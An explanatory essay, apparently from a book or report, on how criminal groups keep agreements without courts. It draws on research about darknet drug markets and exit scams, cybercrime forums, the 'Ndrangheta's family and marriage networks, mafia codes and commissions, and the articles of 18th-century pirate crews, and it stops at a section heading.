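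*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) examines sales on Silk Road, the first large cryptomarket. Sellers with a better record charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with a bad record or none. *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs* (Ruiter, 2019) stresses that these traders were anonymous and also couldn't turn to a court.

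A comparison like this can't fully separate the value of a rating from the value of better drugs. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) separated the two more clearly by studying sellers who lost their ratings when one of the two dominant markets unexpectedly disappeared and they had to start again elsewhere. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average and took about three months to recover. A 1 percent increase in a seller's rating raised the price by about 1 percent. They calculated that sellers whom buyers could identify as good earned $1,650 more a week.

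These figures allow a rough estimate of what a seller loses by cheating. Suppose he cheats his customers, changes his name and needs 13 weeks to rebuild his reputation, while the gap in earnings closes steadily. He loses about half of 13 × $1,650, or roughly $11,000. That is more than he would gain by keeping $5,000 for drugs he hasn't posted, but if customers have paid him $20,000, he may do better to disappear.

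Studies disagree about how much ratings matter. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, cite a review of research on online markets in which about 41 percent of studies found that a good reputation either had no effect on prices or lowered them. They suspected that the effect depended on the product, so they examined 10,465 drug deals on Silk Road 3.1, a later market. Ratings affected prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, which buyers can partly check from the packaging and the marks on the pills. They found little evidence that ratings mattered more for drugs with harsher legal penalties. Buyers seem to pay more to sellers with good reputations mainly when they can't judge the quality themselves.

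Taylor (2026), in *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, compared 43,208 listings on another market, AlphaBay, for products including weapons, counterfeits and stolen financial data as well as drugs. Better ratings went with higher prices for nearly every kind of product, while favorable written reviews went with higher prices for fewer kinds.

Sellers also fake reputations by opening false accounts and praising themselves, according to *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (2023). Even a genuine record can't rule out cheating later. A seller who plans to retire poses the last-deal problem described earlier, and a high rating brings him more customers to cheat before he leaves.

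### Escrow and the exit scam

Escrow reduces what a seller can steal. The buyer pays the market, which holds the money until the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived, so a seller who sends nothing doesn't get paid. But the buyer can receive the drugs and deny it, so somebody has to settle disputes. *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users* notes in its review of research on cryptomarkets that the market's operators usually do this. These third-party enforcers already hold the money, so they can enforce a ruling without finding or hurting anybody.

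The operators of a trusted online market can steal all of their users' deposits by closing the site without warning, which is called an "exit scam". The operators of Sheep Marketplace did this in late 2013, after its drug listings had grown from 855 to 4,165. They claimed that a seller had stolen $6 million in bitcoin from the site, but they reportedly took $44 million themselves.

The condition for a self-enforcing agreement shows why the temptation is so strong. Suppose a market takes 5 percent of every sale and holds each payment for two weeks. At any time it then holds half a month's sales, which is equal to ten months of commission. If the operators expect a 10 percent chance each month that the police will shut them down, their discount factor is at most 0.9, and all their commission from now on is worth at most

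1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 months' commission.

Cryptomarket operators gain about as much by stealing users' deposits as by staying honest and collecting commissions. Growth doesn't make honesty more attractive, because deposits and commissions rise together, and any new sign of danger makes theft the better choice. Cryptomarkets rarely last longer than a year, so a 10 percent monthly risk of closure is plausible.

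Bitcoin users can partly protect themselves against theft by a market's operators by setting up a payment that takes two of three keys to release. The buyer, the seller and the market hold one key each. The operators can't take the money alone, but they can decide a dispute by siding with one party, so they could still take a bribe.

Exit scams, in which a market's operators vanish with their customers' money, have destroyed individual markets without ending the trade. After Sheep Marketplace and Atlantis disappeared this way, many traders moved to Silk Road 2.0. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* observes that operators compete to offer a trustworthy system, so one market can profit for a time when another steals from its customers.

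### Cybercriminals who prefer to meet

Hackers and fraudsters use similar arrangements on forums where they trade stolen card numbers, software and money-laundering services. In The Paypers' interview *Inside the business of cybercrime*, Lusthaus described the forums' arbitration and escrow as surprisingly professional. Forum officers both write and enforce the rules. But according to a London School of Economics review of his book *Industry of Anonymity*, this enforcement is relatively weak. A forum can expel cheats, but they may come back under other names.

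Many cybercriminals work with people they have met in person. Lusthaus told the University of Oxford that he had expected a purely virtual world and was surprised by how many offenders knew each other offline. Some met online and then face to face, while others knew each other before they planned their first scam. OUPblog describes one kind of online fraud as a local cottage industry in which many offenders know each other and work together in person.

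*Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?* (Lusthaus 2018) draws on interviews with former cybercriminals. Such evidence may exaggerate the importance of meeting in person, because police can find a group that shares an office more easily than strangers who never learn each other's names. Still, a preference for meeting makes sense, because someone who knows where a partner lives can ask the neighbors about him before trusting him with money, and can find him after a theft.

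## Do family ties make a criminal organization harder to break?

The 'Ndrangheta is the mafia of Calabria, the region at the southern tip of mainland Italy. Two of its members may have grown up in the same house. Catino, Aziani and Rocchi (2026), in *Marrying for power*, describe its basic unit, the 'ndrina, as a patriarchal family related by blood. A member's son counts as a young man of honor from birth, although he is formally admitted in a later ritual.

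A new member starts at the lowest rank, picciotto, and can rise to camorrista and then sgarrista. A smaller upper society has its own, higher ranks, beginning with santista. The 'ndrine of a town usually form a larger unit called a locale, and a coordinating body stands above the locali.

Cosa Nostra calls its units families, but it limits the number of relatives in each because a group of brothers might put one another's interests ahead of everyone else's.

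### Why a cousin might keep his word

Kinship could support an agreement in several ways, some with better evidence than others. One is long acquaintance. A boss who recruits his nephew has watched him for twenty years, and no undercover officer can pass as the nephew. Catino and colleagues argue that relatives make trustworthy recruits who already know the rules. But a boss may know a neighbor's son just as well, so acquaintance alone can't explain why he would prefer the nephew.

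Relatives also expect to deal with each other for the rest of their lives. The pair in the first section valued the next deal at 0.9 but had only a one-half chance of reaching it, and the product, 0.45, was below the threshold of 0.5. If a brother takes over the business and honors the debts in half of the cases where a partner goes to prison or dies, the chance of another deal rises to 0.75 and the product to 0.675, so both partners do better to stay honest. This advantage disappears if the police arrest both brothers together. The 'Ndrangheta's survival since the mid-19th century fits this account, but it would fit the others too.

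A relative can also serve as a hostage. When Emanuele Mancuso, who came from a powerful clan, began to cooperate with the authorities, his mother and the mother of his newborn child used the baby to pressure him. An aunt reminded him how unwell his mother was. King Stephen could not bring himself to kill another man's son whom he held hostage, and a grandmother is even less likely to harm her own grandchild. The threat that the informer will never see the child again is more believable, and a family can carry it out without violence. The Mancuso case is good evidence that relatives apply such pressure, though he cooperated anyway.

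Finally, a witness from a blood family must accuse his own father or brothers. The state can move relatives to safety if his testimony endangers them, but it can do nothing for those he is helping to send to prison. In Italy, a mafia member who testifies against the organization in return for benefits is called a collaborator of justice, or pentito. At the end of 2024, the state was protecting 707 collaborators and 2,134 of their relatives, about three for each collaborator, according to the interior ministry's annual *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025).

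### Blood ties and shared violence

Campana and Varese's *Cooperation in criminal organizations* (2013) drew on several months of police phone taps on a Camorra clan near Naples and on a Russian Mafia group that had moved to Rome in the mid-1990s. Campana and Varese examined whether a family tie or shared information about violence predicted how often two members were in contact.

An ordinary statistical test would treat one talkative man's habits as many separate pieces of evidence, because he appears in many pairs of members. To account for this, Campana and Varese repeatedly shuffled the members' positions in the network and checked how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one they observed.

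Members who had shared information about violence were in contact more often. This effect was stronger than that of kinship in both groups, even though relatives formed the Camorra clan. Washington Monthly concludes that blood ties are not special. On this view, criminals stop relying on kinship when they find a better guarantee, much as modern employers hire on merit rather than family ties.

The study probably doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Frequent phone calls are a sign of cooperation, but they don't show that anyone kept a promise. Brothers who eat together every evening also have less need to phone each other, which would make kinship look weaker than it is. And neither group belonged to the 'Ndrangheta, where birth largely decides who can join.

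### Marriages between clans

A clan can gain relatives faster by marriage than by waiting for children to grow up, and some of these marriages are clearly arranged for business. In 2014, parents in the Coluccio family forced their 13-year-old daughter to become engaged to a boss's nephew to get into the Commisso family's drug business.

Until recently, most evidence for such strategies came from individual cases like this one. Catino, Rocchi and Vittucci Marzetti (2022) carried out the first large study, *The network of interfamily marriages in 'Ndrangheta*, with information on more than 4,600 members. They found that the marriage network consisted of several close-knit groups, each built around powerful families with many connections, and had no single center.

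The 2026 study examined the same records more closely. They come from family trees in sealed court documents and from about 50,000 pages on 40 investigations that the researchers chose at random from a list of 192. Of 1,062 marriages, 59 were within a clan and 1,003 were between clans. The largest connected part of the network contained 623 clans and 906 marriages. Some pairs of clans had intermarried more than once, so these marriages formed 770 separate alliances.

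The researchers took their list of powerful clans from an investigative television program, and 17 of those clans appeared in the network. Powerful clans had marriage ties to seven or eight other clans on average, and ordinary clans to two or three. Police attention may explain some of this difference, because a clan that investigators watch closely will have more of its weddings on file and is also more likely to appear on such a list.

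The researchers then simulated deleting alliances at random and counted how many pairs of clans could still reach each other through some chain of marriages. Deleting half of the alliances that involved a powerful clan reduced the number of connected pairs by 15 percent, compared with 40 percent for half of the alliances between ordinary clans. There are far more alliances between ordinary clans, so deleting half of them removes many more links. But even when the researchers deleted 100 of each kind, losing the ordinary ones reduced the number of connected pairs by about twice as much. A powerful clan has several overlapping alliances and can lose one without being cut off, whereas a marriage between two ordinary clans may be the only link between two parts of the network.

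Catino and colleagues suggest that the police could fragment the organization faster by targeting these minor alliances. It isn't clear how, since arresting a husband doesn't undo the family ties his marriage created. The records are consistent with the idea that clans use marriage to secure agreements, but because they list weddings and not later deals or quarrels, they can't show that in-laws cheat each other less. The network combines several decades of marriages, so it may look more tightly connected than it was in any one year.

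Marrying within the clan keeps property and secrets in the family but brings in no allies. About 11 percent of marriages in the powerful families were within the clan, compared with 4 percent in the others. The powerful families varied widely. A quarter of the Barbaro clan's marriages were within the extended family, while the records contain no such marriage for the Papalia.

### How many members have talked?

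If it is hard to accuse one's own family, the 'Ndrangheta should produce few collaborators, and Catino and colleagues report that it has the fewest of any Italian mafia. In an official count from a few years ago, 148 of roughly 890 protected collaborators (17 percent) came from the 'Ndrangheta and about 187 (21 percent) came from Cosa Nostra.

The comparison depends on the size of each organization, and estimates of mafia membership are rough. If both had 5,000 members, there would be about 30 collaborators for every thousand members of the 'Ndrangheta and 37 for every thousand of Cosa Nostra. If the 'Ndrangheta had 10,000 members, its figure would fall to 15, less than half of Cosa Nostra's. In both cases the 'Ndrangheta has fewer collaborators per member, as would be expected if family ties discourage collaboration, but the difference could be modest or large.

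These counts also include only people under protection at the time, not everyone who has ever testified. In 2024 the state ended protection for 207 collaborators and provisionally admitted 71 new ones, so the total can shrink while members continue to come forward. Prosecutors put heavy pressure on Cosa Nostra in the 1980s and 1990s, before they paid as much attention to Calabria. Some of the difference may come from that earlier pressure rather than from family ties.

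### What a clan pays for relying on relatives

Catino and colleagues describe a dilemma in which recruiting relatives improves security but may leave a criminal organization short of skills. A boss with four sons and six nephews has ten boys to choose from, and he may need a money launderer when all ten are better suited to collecting debts. Catino and colleagues also note that the 'Ndrangheta has been very successful in business despite this dilemma.

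Clans can get around the shortage by using skilled outsiders without admitting them. Gazzetta del Sud's *Processo d'Appello di Rinascita Scott. I giudici riscrivono la maxi inchiesta* (2025) reported that an appeal court confirmed in December 2025 that Giancarlo Pittelli, a lawyer and former member of parliament, had assisted the 'Ndrangheta from outside. The court sentenced him to seven years and eight months. A lawyer like this brings expertise but none of the guarantees that a nephew would, so the clan needs some other hold over him.

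Sons also inherit their fathers' enemies. Fear of revenge by a man's brothers may deter a first killing, but once somebody has died, those brothers make the violence hard to stop. In the Calabrian village of San Luca, two groups of families fell out in 1991 after young men threw eggs during carnival. The feud was still going in August 2007, when gunmen killed six people outside a restaurant in Duisburg, Germany. A marriage can help end a feud, but it also gives each side more relatives to avenge if the peace fails.

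Kinship seems to make betrayal rarer but more destructive to the family concerned. A street dealer may know only his supplier, but a boss's son can do great damage because he knows his father's houses, friends and habits, and which cousins attended meetings. He knows much less about families in other towns, so the harm is likely to fall mainly on his own clan.

### Can a family business move north?

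Recruiting relatives might make it harder for a criminal organization to expand far from home. Varese's 2006 article on how mafias migrate compared two places in northern Italy. Members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, established themselves in Bardonecchia, a ski resort near the French border, but failed to do so in Verona, although Calabrian migrants had moved to both.

Varese's explanation is mainly about demand. Bardonecchia had a construction boom, builders who wanted to keep competitors out, and migrant laborers without union protection. Mafiosi could serve the builders and control the laborers. In Verona they found a drug market but little demand for protection among local businesses. This fits Gambetta's account of Sicily and suggests that having relatives in a town isn't enough to create a mafia there.

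Kinship doesn't seem to have prevented expansion either, because brothers and cousins can emigrate too. In November 2026 Italy's highest court upheld life sentences for three 'Ndrangheta bosses from the Calabrian town of Cutro over murders in the northern region of Emilia-Romagna, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Processo Aemilia* (2026). The murders took place in 1992, so clans from Cutro have been active there for more than three decades.

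### Arresting whole families

If a brother can replace any man who goes to prison, police can try arresting the brothers together. On December 19, 2019, about 3,000 officers arrested 334 people in Operation Rinascita-Scott, which targeted the clans of Vibo Valentia, a province in Calabria. The chief prosecutor, Nicola Gratteri, announced that the operation had wiped out the 'Ndrangheta's leadership in the province.

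The courts have since narrowed the case considerably. CalabriaNews24's *Rinascita Scott, il conto (4.217.069,67 euro) dopo il boato* compares the announcement with the verdicts. In November 2023 judges in the main trial convicted 207 of 338 defendants and acquitted the rest. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled on 215 people, upholding or revising 154 convictions, acquitting 50 and finding that time had run out on the charges against 11.

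Investigators can use a surname to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove what any one relative did. The appeal judges kept the 30-year sentence of Luigi Mancuso, the head of Emanuele's clan. They acquitted Pasquale Bonavota, whom prosecutors had described as the boss of the town of Sant'Onofrio, but convicted three other members of his family.

A separate group of defendants chose a fast-track procedure, and their cases were not over in late 2026 either. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Rinascita Scott, Appello bis per 15 imputati* (2026) reported that in October, prosecutors in a repeat appeal asked for sentences of up to 20 years for 15 of them. It is too early to know whether the arrests broke the clans. Even final convictions wouldn't prove that they did, because younger relatives may already have taken over.

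### Leaving without testifying

Children can keep a parent in a clan or give the parent a reason to leave. Giuseppina Pesce, from a clan in the Calabrian town of Rosarno, began testifying against her relatives in 2010. She stopped the next year under pressure over her children, then resumed because she wanted them to have a different life.

A program called *Liberi di scegliere* ("Free to Choose"), started in 2012 at the juvenile court in Reggio Calabria, offers mothers another way out. Judges can remove a child from a 'Ndrangheta family if the upbringing puts the child at risk, and some mothers have asked for help to leave as well. A mother can leave without becoming a collaborator, so she doesn't have to accuse her husband or father in court. Each boy who leaves is also a recruit the clan can't easily replace with a stranger. Critics object that the state may end up taking children away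 because of their surname.

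## How do mafias govern their members and settle disputes between families?

Cosa Nostra limits the number of relatives in each family, so it can't rely on blood ties to keep its members from fighting each other. It relies instead on rules, hearings before a boss, and a standing commission of bosses that regulates relations among the families.

Mafia members often quarrel because they can't put their deals in writing. In *Cosa Nostra Courts*, Thompson (2022) used FBI reports from 1959 to 1977 to study the American Mafia, which its members call Cosa Nostra. He notes that spoken agreements leave out most of what might go wrong. If police raid a gambling den, for example, the partners have to argue afterward about who bears the loss.

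When a member settles such an argument by violence, others pay most of the cost. Suppose a soldier, the lowest rank of member, can gain $10,000 by killing a rival, and the resulting investigation costs each of the family's 100 members $1,000. The soldier gains $9,000 overall, while the family as a whole loses $90,000.

### The rules and the quarrels they prevent

A Sicilian mafia family watches a candidate for a long time before initiating him, according to *Family Crisis among the “Men of Honor”* (2004), a Max Planck Research article about Letizia Paoli's work. At the ceremony, the boss explains the rules, and the recruit smears his blood on a picture of the Madonna and burns the picture as he swears loyalty. His membership ends only when he dies, so he can't cheat the others and then resign.

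Police found a typed list of rules in Salvatore Lo Piccolo's briefcase when they arrested the Palermo boss at a hideout in November 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Correct behavior for the modern mobster*. Under the heading "Rights and Duties", the rules barred members from looking at their friends' wives, being seen with the police or stealing from other families. Members had to keep appointments, stay out of bars and be available even if their wives were in labor. Nobody with a relative in the police could join.

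Most of these rules prevent a specific problem. An affair with another member's wife would give the husband a reason to kill and his friends a reason to take sides. A member who takes another family's money turns a private debt into a quarrel between two bosses. Two mafiosi who don't know each other must wait for a third to introduce them, which keeps out impostors. Omertà, the rule of silence toward the authorities, stops a member from using the police against a creditor or an enemy, and it applies even if he is the victim of a serious crime.

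American families had similar rules and added others. A soldier could register a business partner with his captain, the man in charge of his crew, and other members then had to leave that partner and his profits alone. No member could strike another, and even a slap could in principle be punished by death. Only the boss could approve a killing, whether or not the victim was a member. A boss who takes 10 percent of everyone's criminal income would gain $1,000 and lose $10,000 from the killing in the example above, so he would refuse permission.

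Some experts doubted that Lo Piccolo's list was genuine. The journalist Enrico Bellavia thought the rules were accurate, but told the Los Angeles Times that mafiosi had avoided writing things down for generations and that a boss had no need to type out what everyone knew. UPI (2007) relayed the suggestion that Lo Piccolo wrote the list because he worried about undisciplined younger members. Later evidence makes a written code more plausible. ANSA's *Mafia has statute says boss on wiretap* (2023) reported that police had recorded a boss describing a statute written by the Mafia's founders and kept in Palermo.

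The sociologist Maurizio Catino compared the Sicilian and American codes in *Mafia rules. The role of criminal codes in mafia organizations* (2015) and concluded that they help members cooperate, contain violence and protect secrets. Lo Piccolo's list covers cooperation and secrecy much better than violence, since it doesn't forbid killing.

### Do bosses follow the rules?

Nobody has counted how many violations of mafia rules went unpunished. FBI informants said that American families usually killed members who talked, but bosses were more flexible about other offenses. A member who stole from another could escape punishment if he could not have known who the victim was. Many American bosses banned drug dealing because arrests brought publicity, yet the Bonanno family of New York encouraged Sicilian families to expand the heroin trade.

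Powerful men could break even the most basic rules. Luciano Leggio, a mafioso from the Sicilian town of Corleone, murdered his own boss in 1958. About 12 years later the other bosses gave him one of three seats on the Sicilian commission. By contrast, *Mafia Republic* attributes the 1978 murder of Paolo Violi, a boss in Canada, to his fussy insistence on the rules when he dealt with rich heroin traffickers, who could easily buy the loyalty of another boss's soldiers.

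These cases suggest that the rules restrained ordinary soldiers more than bosses or very rich members. Some of the evidence for the American rules comes from the memoirs of Joseph Bonanno, who ran the Bonanno family for over 30 years and had reason to describe his leadership as orderly.

### A hearing before the boss

A soldier in an American Mafia family who had a complaint first had to take it to his captain. The captain heard both men, questioned witnesses and tried to arrange a settlement. If he failed, he took the case to the boss, who could send it back or hold a formal hearing, which members called a "sit-down".

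The boss usually presided, sometimes with his deputy, his adviser and other captains. Each disputant's captain normally spoke for him, and the boss could interrupt with questions. Nobody could leave the room. The panel could vote, but more often the boss decided alone, within a few hours. He could impose anything from a reprimand to death, and he chose the men who would carry out a killing.

Quick rulings mattered because angry members might not wait for them. When Carl Rizzo, a member of the Buffalo family, accused two partners in a lending business of not repaying him, their boss ruled within two days of hearing about it. Joseph Valachi, a New York soldier who later testified against the Mafia, wrote that the city had 4,000 to 5,000 members and hearings almost every day. Even one hearing a day would be about one a year for every 12 members.

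Thompson argues that the boss's share of everyone's income made him a fair judge, because a ruling that one side refused to accept could lead to a costly fight. His share does give him a good reason to keep the peace, but he may still favor one man over another if that man earns ten times as much. Friendship could also influence him. A Philadelphia member called Jimmy approached his boss, Angelo Bruno, through an intermediary because Bruno was a close friend of Jimmy's opponent.

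### Three commissions

A boss can't settle a dispute with another family in this way, because its members don't have to obey him. In 1931, after a war in New York, American families created the Commission to settle such disputes. Its members were the bosses of nine leading families, five of them from New York. A boss brought the dispute to them, and they heard both sides and decided by majority vote. They also heard appeals against a boss's ruling. Bosses disliked this, and Bruno pressed Jimmy and his opponent to settle because he thought taking the case to the Commission would make them all look ridiculous.

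The Sicilians set up their own commission for the province of Palermo in 1957 or 1958, after American bosses suggested it. Each member was supposed to represent three neighboring families. The province had about 46 families, which implies around 15 seats, but the first commission had only a little more than ten members. The founders wanted ordinary soldiers to sit on it to keep the bosses from gaining even more power, but some bosses threatened to abandon the project and took seats themselves.

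In Calabria, custom once prevented outsiders from intervening in a feud. After a war that killed about 700 people, the 'Ndrangheta created a body called the Provincia in 1991. A police investigation known as Crimine, which led to about 300 arrests in July 2010, gave the public its first detailed view of how the Provincia worked. Recordings showed that the clans had chosen an elderly man from Rosarno, Domenico Oppedisano, to head it. He presided and looked after the rules, but he couldn't command the clans.

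| Body | Created | Who sits on it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Commission | 1931 | Bosses of nine leading families | Disputes between families, and appeals |
| Sicilian commission (Palermo) | 1957–58 | One member for every three neighboring families | Disputes between families, and killings of officials, journalists or another family's members |
| 'Ndrangheta's Provincia | 1991 | Representatives of three districts of Reggio Calabria province | Disputes between local units, before they use violence |

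None of these bodies had a force of its own, so they depended on the families to carry out their decisions. In *The Origins of the Second Mafia War*, Dickie (2004) describes the case of Leonardo Vitale, a Palermo mafioso who confessed to the police in 1973. Vitale had killed another mafioso on the orders of his uncle, who was also his boss, and the uncle later told him that the commission had wanted the man dead. Vitale also said that Totò Riina, a member of the commission, came in person to rule on a dispute between Vitale's family and its neighbors.

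Sometimes several families carried out a punishment together. In 1969, gunmen from Corleone, Palermo and Riesi, a town on the other side of the island, killed the boss Michele Cavataio. Other mafiosi held him responsible for a war in the early 1960s, in which he had reportedly killed a man and let a rival take the blame. By sending men from different families, the bosses made revenge very difficult, since Cavataio's friends would have had to fight all those families.

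A threat like this works only if most bosses are willing to join in, but each may prefer to leave the fighting to the others. The first Sicilian commission broke down in the war that Cavataio helped to start. After a heroin deal went wrong, its members took sides instead of settling the dispute. The commission dissolved in 1963, after a car bomb killed seven police and military officers and the state began mass arrests.

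Thompson thinks mafias create commissions when avoiding police attention becomes more valuable. In New York, the police threatened to arrest everybody if the 1931 war continued. In Sicily, he argues, bosses needed more secrecy in 1957 because they were expanding into the international heroin trade. But the Palermo families had also just fought a war over the city's wholesale market, and survivors of a war have plenty of reason to want peace even if the police ignore it. The timing of these commissions doesn't show which explanation is right.

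### Do commissions reduce killing?

Catino (2014) compared Cosa Nostra, the 'Ndrangheta and the Camorra in *How Do Mafias Organize?* and found that mafias with stronger central coordination committed fewer ordinary murders but killed more politicians, magistrates and other officials. Both results make sense, because a central body can restrain families from killing and can also organize attacks on officials.

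Thompson cites Catino's figures that mafia killings in Calabria averaged 2.6 a year per 100,000 residents between 1983 and 2012, and that Sicilian mafiosi have killed at least 231 officials and other prominent people since the second half of the 19th century. The Sicilian total covers about a hundred years before the commission existed, so central coordination can't explain all of those killings.

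Thompson gives a rate of 0.43 killings per 100,000 residents a year for New York between 1970 and 2003. The Calabrian rate is six times as high, but New York has many more residents outside the Mafia. With about 2 million people in Calabria and 7.5 million in New York, the rates imply roughly 52 killings a year in Calabria and 32 in New York. If the two places had similar numbers of mafiosi, those in Calabria were less than twice as likely to be killed this way. The Calabrian average also includes the entire war that ended in 1991, before the Provincia existed.

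The Provincia may have prevented many feuds in the province of Reggio Calabria, but it did not end them all. Giacomo Lauro, the witness who described the exchange of hostages with Colombian suppliers, said that it ended all the wars there. Thompson reports that feuds have greatly declined since then, but the San Luca feud, in the same province, was still going in 2007.

### How the Corleonesi captured the Sicilian commission

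The bosses revived the Sicilian commission in 1970 under Leggio, Gaetano Badalamenti and Stefano Bontate. Riina often sat in for Leggio, who was in hiding. According to Dickie, the first commission had mainly limited the power of the family bosses, but the new one reorganized the families from the top down. Anyone who controlled it could now influence who ran the families.

Riina and another Corleone mafioso, Bernardo Provenzano, secretly recruited allies inside other families, breaking the rule that a member owes loyalty to his own family. These men became known as the Corleonesi, though many came from elsewhere. In 1978 Riina accused Badalamenti of organizing the murder of a boss allied with Corleone, and got the commission to expel him. Michele Greco, an ally of Riina, took Badalamenti's place. The Corleonesi also killed two bosses in other provinces, and Riina backed their successors.

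The expulsion looked like a punishment for breaking the rules, so the other bosses had less reason to see it as an attack on themselves. Even suspicious bosses couldn't tell whom to trust. Suppose a boss on a commission of ten suspects Riina and confides in two of the other eight members, four of whom secretly support Riina. The chance that neither confidant supports Riina is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21 percent.

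Gunmen killed Bontate in April 1981 and his ally Salvatore Inzerillo less than three weeks later. Rosario Riccobono, an old friend of Bontate who had secretly changed sides, then invited members of the two dead men's families to a meeting, and most of those who went disappeared. In late 1982 the Corleonesi killed Riccobono and about 20 of his associates. Max Planck Research estimates that the war killed at least 150 people in Sicily, while Gambetta puts the deaths at 500 and others put them as high as 1,000.

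The commission survived the war, but it now mostly approved what Riina and Provenzano had already decided. This complicates Catino's finding. A centralized mafia may have fewer ordinary murders because its commission settles disputes well, or because one faction has already killed its rivals. Under Riina, the commission also ordered attacks on judges and politicians that provoked a severe response from the state. Paoli argues that the original purpose of such bodies was to keep violence low enough to avoid that kind of response.

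### Why no American boss did the same

An American boss had less to gain by taking control of the Commission. A former boss testified that the Commission had nothing to do with whom a family killed or did business with. Its members also came from several cities, so a New York boss who wanted to dominate them would have needed to place allies in families far from his own territory. Thompson would add that American bosses had more to fear from the police, because Sicilian mafiosi could bribe or intimidate officials more easily.

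At least one American boss seems to have tried something similar. In the early 1960s, according to most accounts, Joseph Bonanno and his ally Joseph Magliocco planned to kill two other members of the Commission, Carlo Gambino and Tommy Lucchese. They gave the job to Joseph Colombo, who warned the targets instead. The Commission removed both plotters from power, and Colombo took over Magliocco's family. Bonanno denied the plot.

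Colombo could expect a reward for the warning because the Commission was still strong enough to protect him. Many of Riina's allies, by contrast, had already gained from helping him, and by 1981 any who changed their minds had few people left to warn. Luck also mattered, since a more loyal gunman might have killed Gambino and Lucchese before anyone found out.

The Commission was less successful at protecting bosses from their own men. In December 1985 John Gotti arranged the murder of his boss, Paul Castellano, without the Commission's approval and took over the Gambino family. By then Castellano and other New York bosses were facing trial for running the Commission, and convictions in 1986 removed several of the men who might have punished Gotti.

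## Why did pirates write and keep constitutions?

Many pirate crews of the early 18th century could vote their captain out, whereas John Gotti had to murder his boss to replace him. In *Under the Banner of King Death*, Rediker (1981) estimates that about 5,000 British and American pirates were active between 1716 and 1726. Many crews wrote down their rules, which they called articles, and swore to obey them before they sailed.

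In *An-arrgh-chy*, the economist Leeson (2007) treats pirates' articles as constitutions that let criminals cooperate without a state. An average pirate crew had about 80 men, while a 200-ton merchant ship carried 13 to 17, and Blackbeard had 300 on one ship. The pirates were armed and had stolen everything aboard, usually including the ship. Nobody had a legal claim to the loot, no owner had put anyone in charge, and no court would hear a complaint.

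Suppose one pirate in a crew of 80 hides £80 of silver that the men should have shared equally. He gains £79, and each of the others loses £1. Few men would risk a sword fight over £1, so the thief may get away with it unless the crew has agreed in advance to act together.

### What merchant sailors put up with

Rediker could trace the earlier work of 157 pirates, and 144 of them had served on merchant ships. A typical merchant ship belonged to a dozen or more investors who stayed ashore and couldn't watch the crew. The investors gave the captain control over food, pay, work and punishment, and often a share in the ship, so that he would protect their cargo.

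A captain with that much power could also cut the sailors' rations for his own benefit, or invent a reason to withhold their wages. Sailors could sue, and some won. But in 1727 a Massachusetts court dismissed the claim of a man whose captain had beaten him with a rope an inch and a half thick for swearing. Mutiny was even riskier, since a rebel's shipmates might lose their nerve. Records show fewer than 60 mutinies on English and American merchant ships between 1700 and 1750, and only about half succeeded.

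Leeson warns against exaggerating the abuse, because captains had to attract crews and word of mistreatment could spread. Still, several pirates blamed cruel captains for their turn to piracy. Pirates owned their stolen ship jointly, so they could limit a captain's power without putting an investor's money at risk.

### The captain and the quartermaster

The captain had complete authority during a chase or a battle, when the crew needed one man to give orders. The rest of the time the majority could overrule him. A second elected officer, the quartermaster, handed out food, chose what to take from a captured ship, divided the plunder, settled quarrels and punished minor offenses. The crew voted on punishments for serious offenses and appointed a jury if the meaning of an article was unclear.

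A pirate captain found it hard to rob his men because he didn't control the food or the plunder. William Snelgrave, a slave trader whom pirates held captive, wrote that some captains borrowed fine clothes from the plunder to impress women ashore. Their crews were furious that they hadn't asked the quartermaster, and said that captains who got away with this would soon take whatever they liked.

The quartermaster had more opportunity to steal, but the articles fixed each man's share, and crews auctioned goods that were hard to divide or value. On one ship the money sat in unguarded chests between decks, where everybody could see if he took any. In 1691 a crew marooned its quartermaster, Samuel Burgess, for cheating over food. A captain and a quartermaster could have conspired, but they would have faced 78 armed men. The quartermaster also had a reason to expose a dishonest captain, since crews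 sometimes replaced a captain with his quartermaster.

Pirate crews could remove their captains, sometimes brutally. Charles Vane's crew voted him out for cowardice. Christopher Moody's crew forced him and twelve supporters into an open boat, and nobody heard from them again.

### The articles of Bartholomew Roberts

Roberts, one of the most successful pirates of the period, commanded as many as 508 men on four ships. His crew had eleven articles, most of them written to prevent a specific kind of quarrel.

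The captain and quartermaster each received two shares of the plunder. The master, boatswain and gunner received one and a half, other officers one and a quarter, and everyone else one. A crew of 80 with five of these other officers would divide its plunder into 84.75 shares, so a prize worth £8,475 would give an ordinary pirate £100 and the captain £200. Any man could check the sum. Fixing the shares beforehand prevented a fight over them after a capture. The terms varied between crews. John Phillips's crew gave its captain only a share and a half, according to DeFalco's *Misson ii Pirate Code A* (2017).

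Roberts's men took turns boarding captured ships, following a list, because those who went could take a set of clothes on top of their share. Anyone who cheated the crew as a whole of even a dollar's worth of plate, jewels or money was to be marooned. If a man robbed a shipmate, the others slit his ears and nose and left him in an inhabited place where he would suffer hardship. Marooning was the harsher penalty, and it makes sense to use it for theft from the common stock, because each man loses so little that nobody may bother to pursue the thief.

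The articles banned striking a shipmate aboard. Men had to settle their quarrels ashore with sword and pistol, where a fight endangered two people instead of the whole ship. Other articles removed common causes of fights by banning gambling for money and keeping women and boys off the ship. The penalty for smuggling a woman aboard in disguise was death. After lights out at eight, anyone who wanted to keep drinking had to do it on the open deck.

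A pirate in battle bore the whole risk of losing a leg but received only about one eightieth of the extra plunder his courage brought in, so he was tempted to hang back. Under the articles, a pirate who lost a limb received 800 dollars from the common stock, and those with lesser injuries received smaller sums. The articles also required men to keep their weapons clean, and set death or marooning as the penalty for deserting in battle.

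Every man had a vote on important matters and an equal right to fresh food and liquor, unless the crew voted to ration them. The equal right to provisions kept the captain from cheating his men over food, which was the easiest way for a merchant captain to cheat his. Nobody could talk of breaking up the crew until each man had £1,000, which was at least 30 years' pay for a merchant seaman. That rule delayed the last-deal problem described in the first section.

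### Why consent helped

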